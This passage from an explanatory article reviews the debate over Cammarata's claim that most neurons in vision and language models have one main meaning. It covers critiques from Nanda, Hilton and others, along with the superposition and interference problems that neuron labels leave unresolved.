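Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in its design and to weak tools. He reports that later improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without a larger model or different training data. He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that has learned one pattern comes to respond to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

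He also returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of them. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the choice of neurons can't explain the increase. Better tools or a different standard for what counts as one meaning could explain part of it. Comparing the 1.7% with Qwen's 90% is even less reliable because the models differ too. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in his newsletter, thezvi, while calling the work "solid".

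### How loose is "one main job"?

People are good at finding a common theme after the fact. The newsletter Hyperdimensional imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and explains that Italy produces all of them. But Italy also produces pasta and shoes, so the explanation is right only if the neuron responds to those too. The V-shape account passes this check, at least informally, since the neuron responds to V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars. "Detects the letters iy" fails because the neuron also responds to "do it yourself", where those letters aren't adjacent. Whether that response is an offshoot of the first meaning or a second meaning depends on the researcher's definition.

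Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

In a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) group the small circuits that each neuron takes part in into "modes". They also test whether a written description predicts when the neuron fires, which is a better standard than whether the description sounds plausible. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable, but the question of definition remains. One of their neurons responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, and a short description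 that ignored the tornadoes would still be right most of the time.

OpenAI employees gave the essay some of its strongest praise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Outside researchers were more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

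Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what activates a neuron is different from knowing how the model uses it. Nanda also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning by itself, such as one for pointed objects, might contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with another, such as one for socks. Cammarata partly agrees that labels aren't enough. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he says he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, so the better question is what a neuron "lets through and what it keeps out".

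Clear neurons wouldn't settle the argument about superposition either. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. For example, if one concept sets two neurons to (1, 1) and another sets them to (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

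Even if each of Llama's 458,752 neurons had a single meaning, their output directions would still have to overlap in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Describing each neuron better doesn't remove the resulting interference weights.

Neurons also cover only the MLPs. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says MLPs are already fairly sparse but expects researchers to need other tools for the rest of the model, including parameter decomposition for attention.
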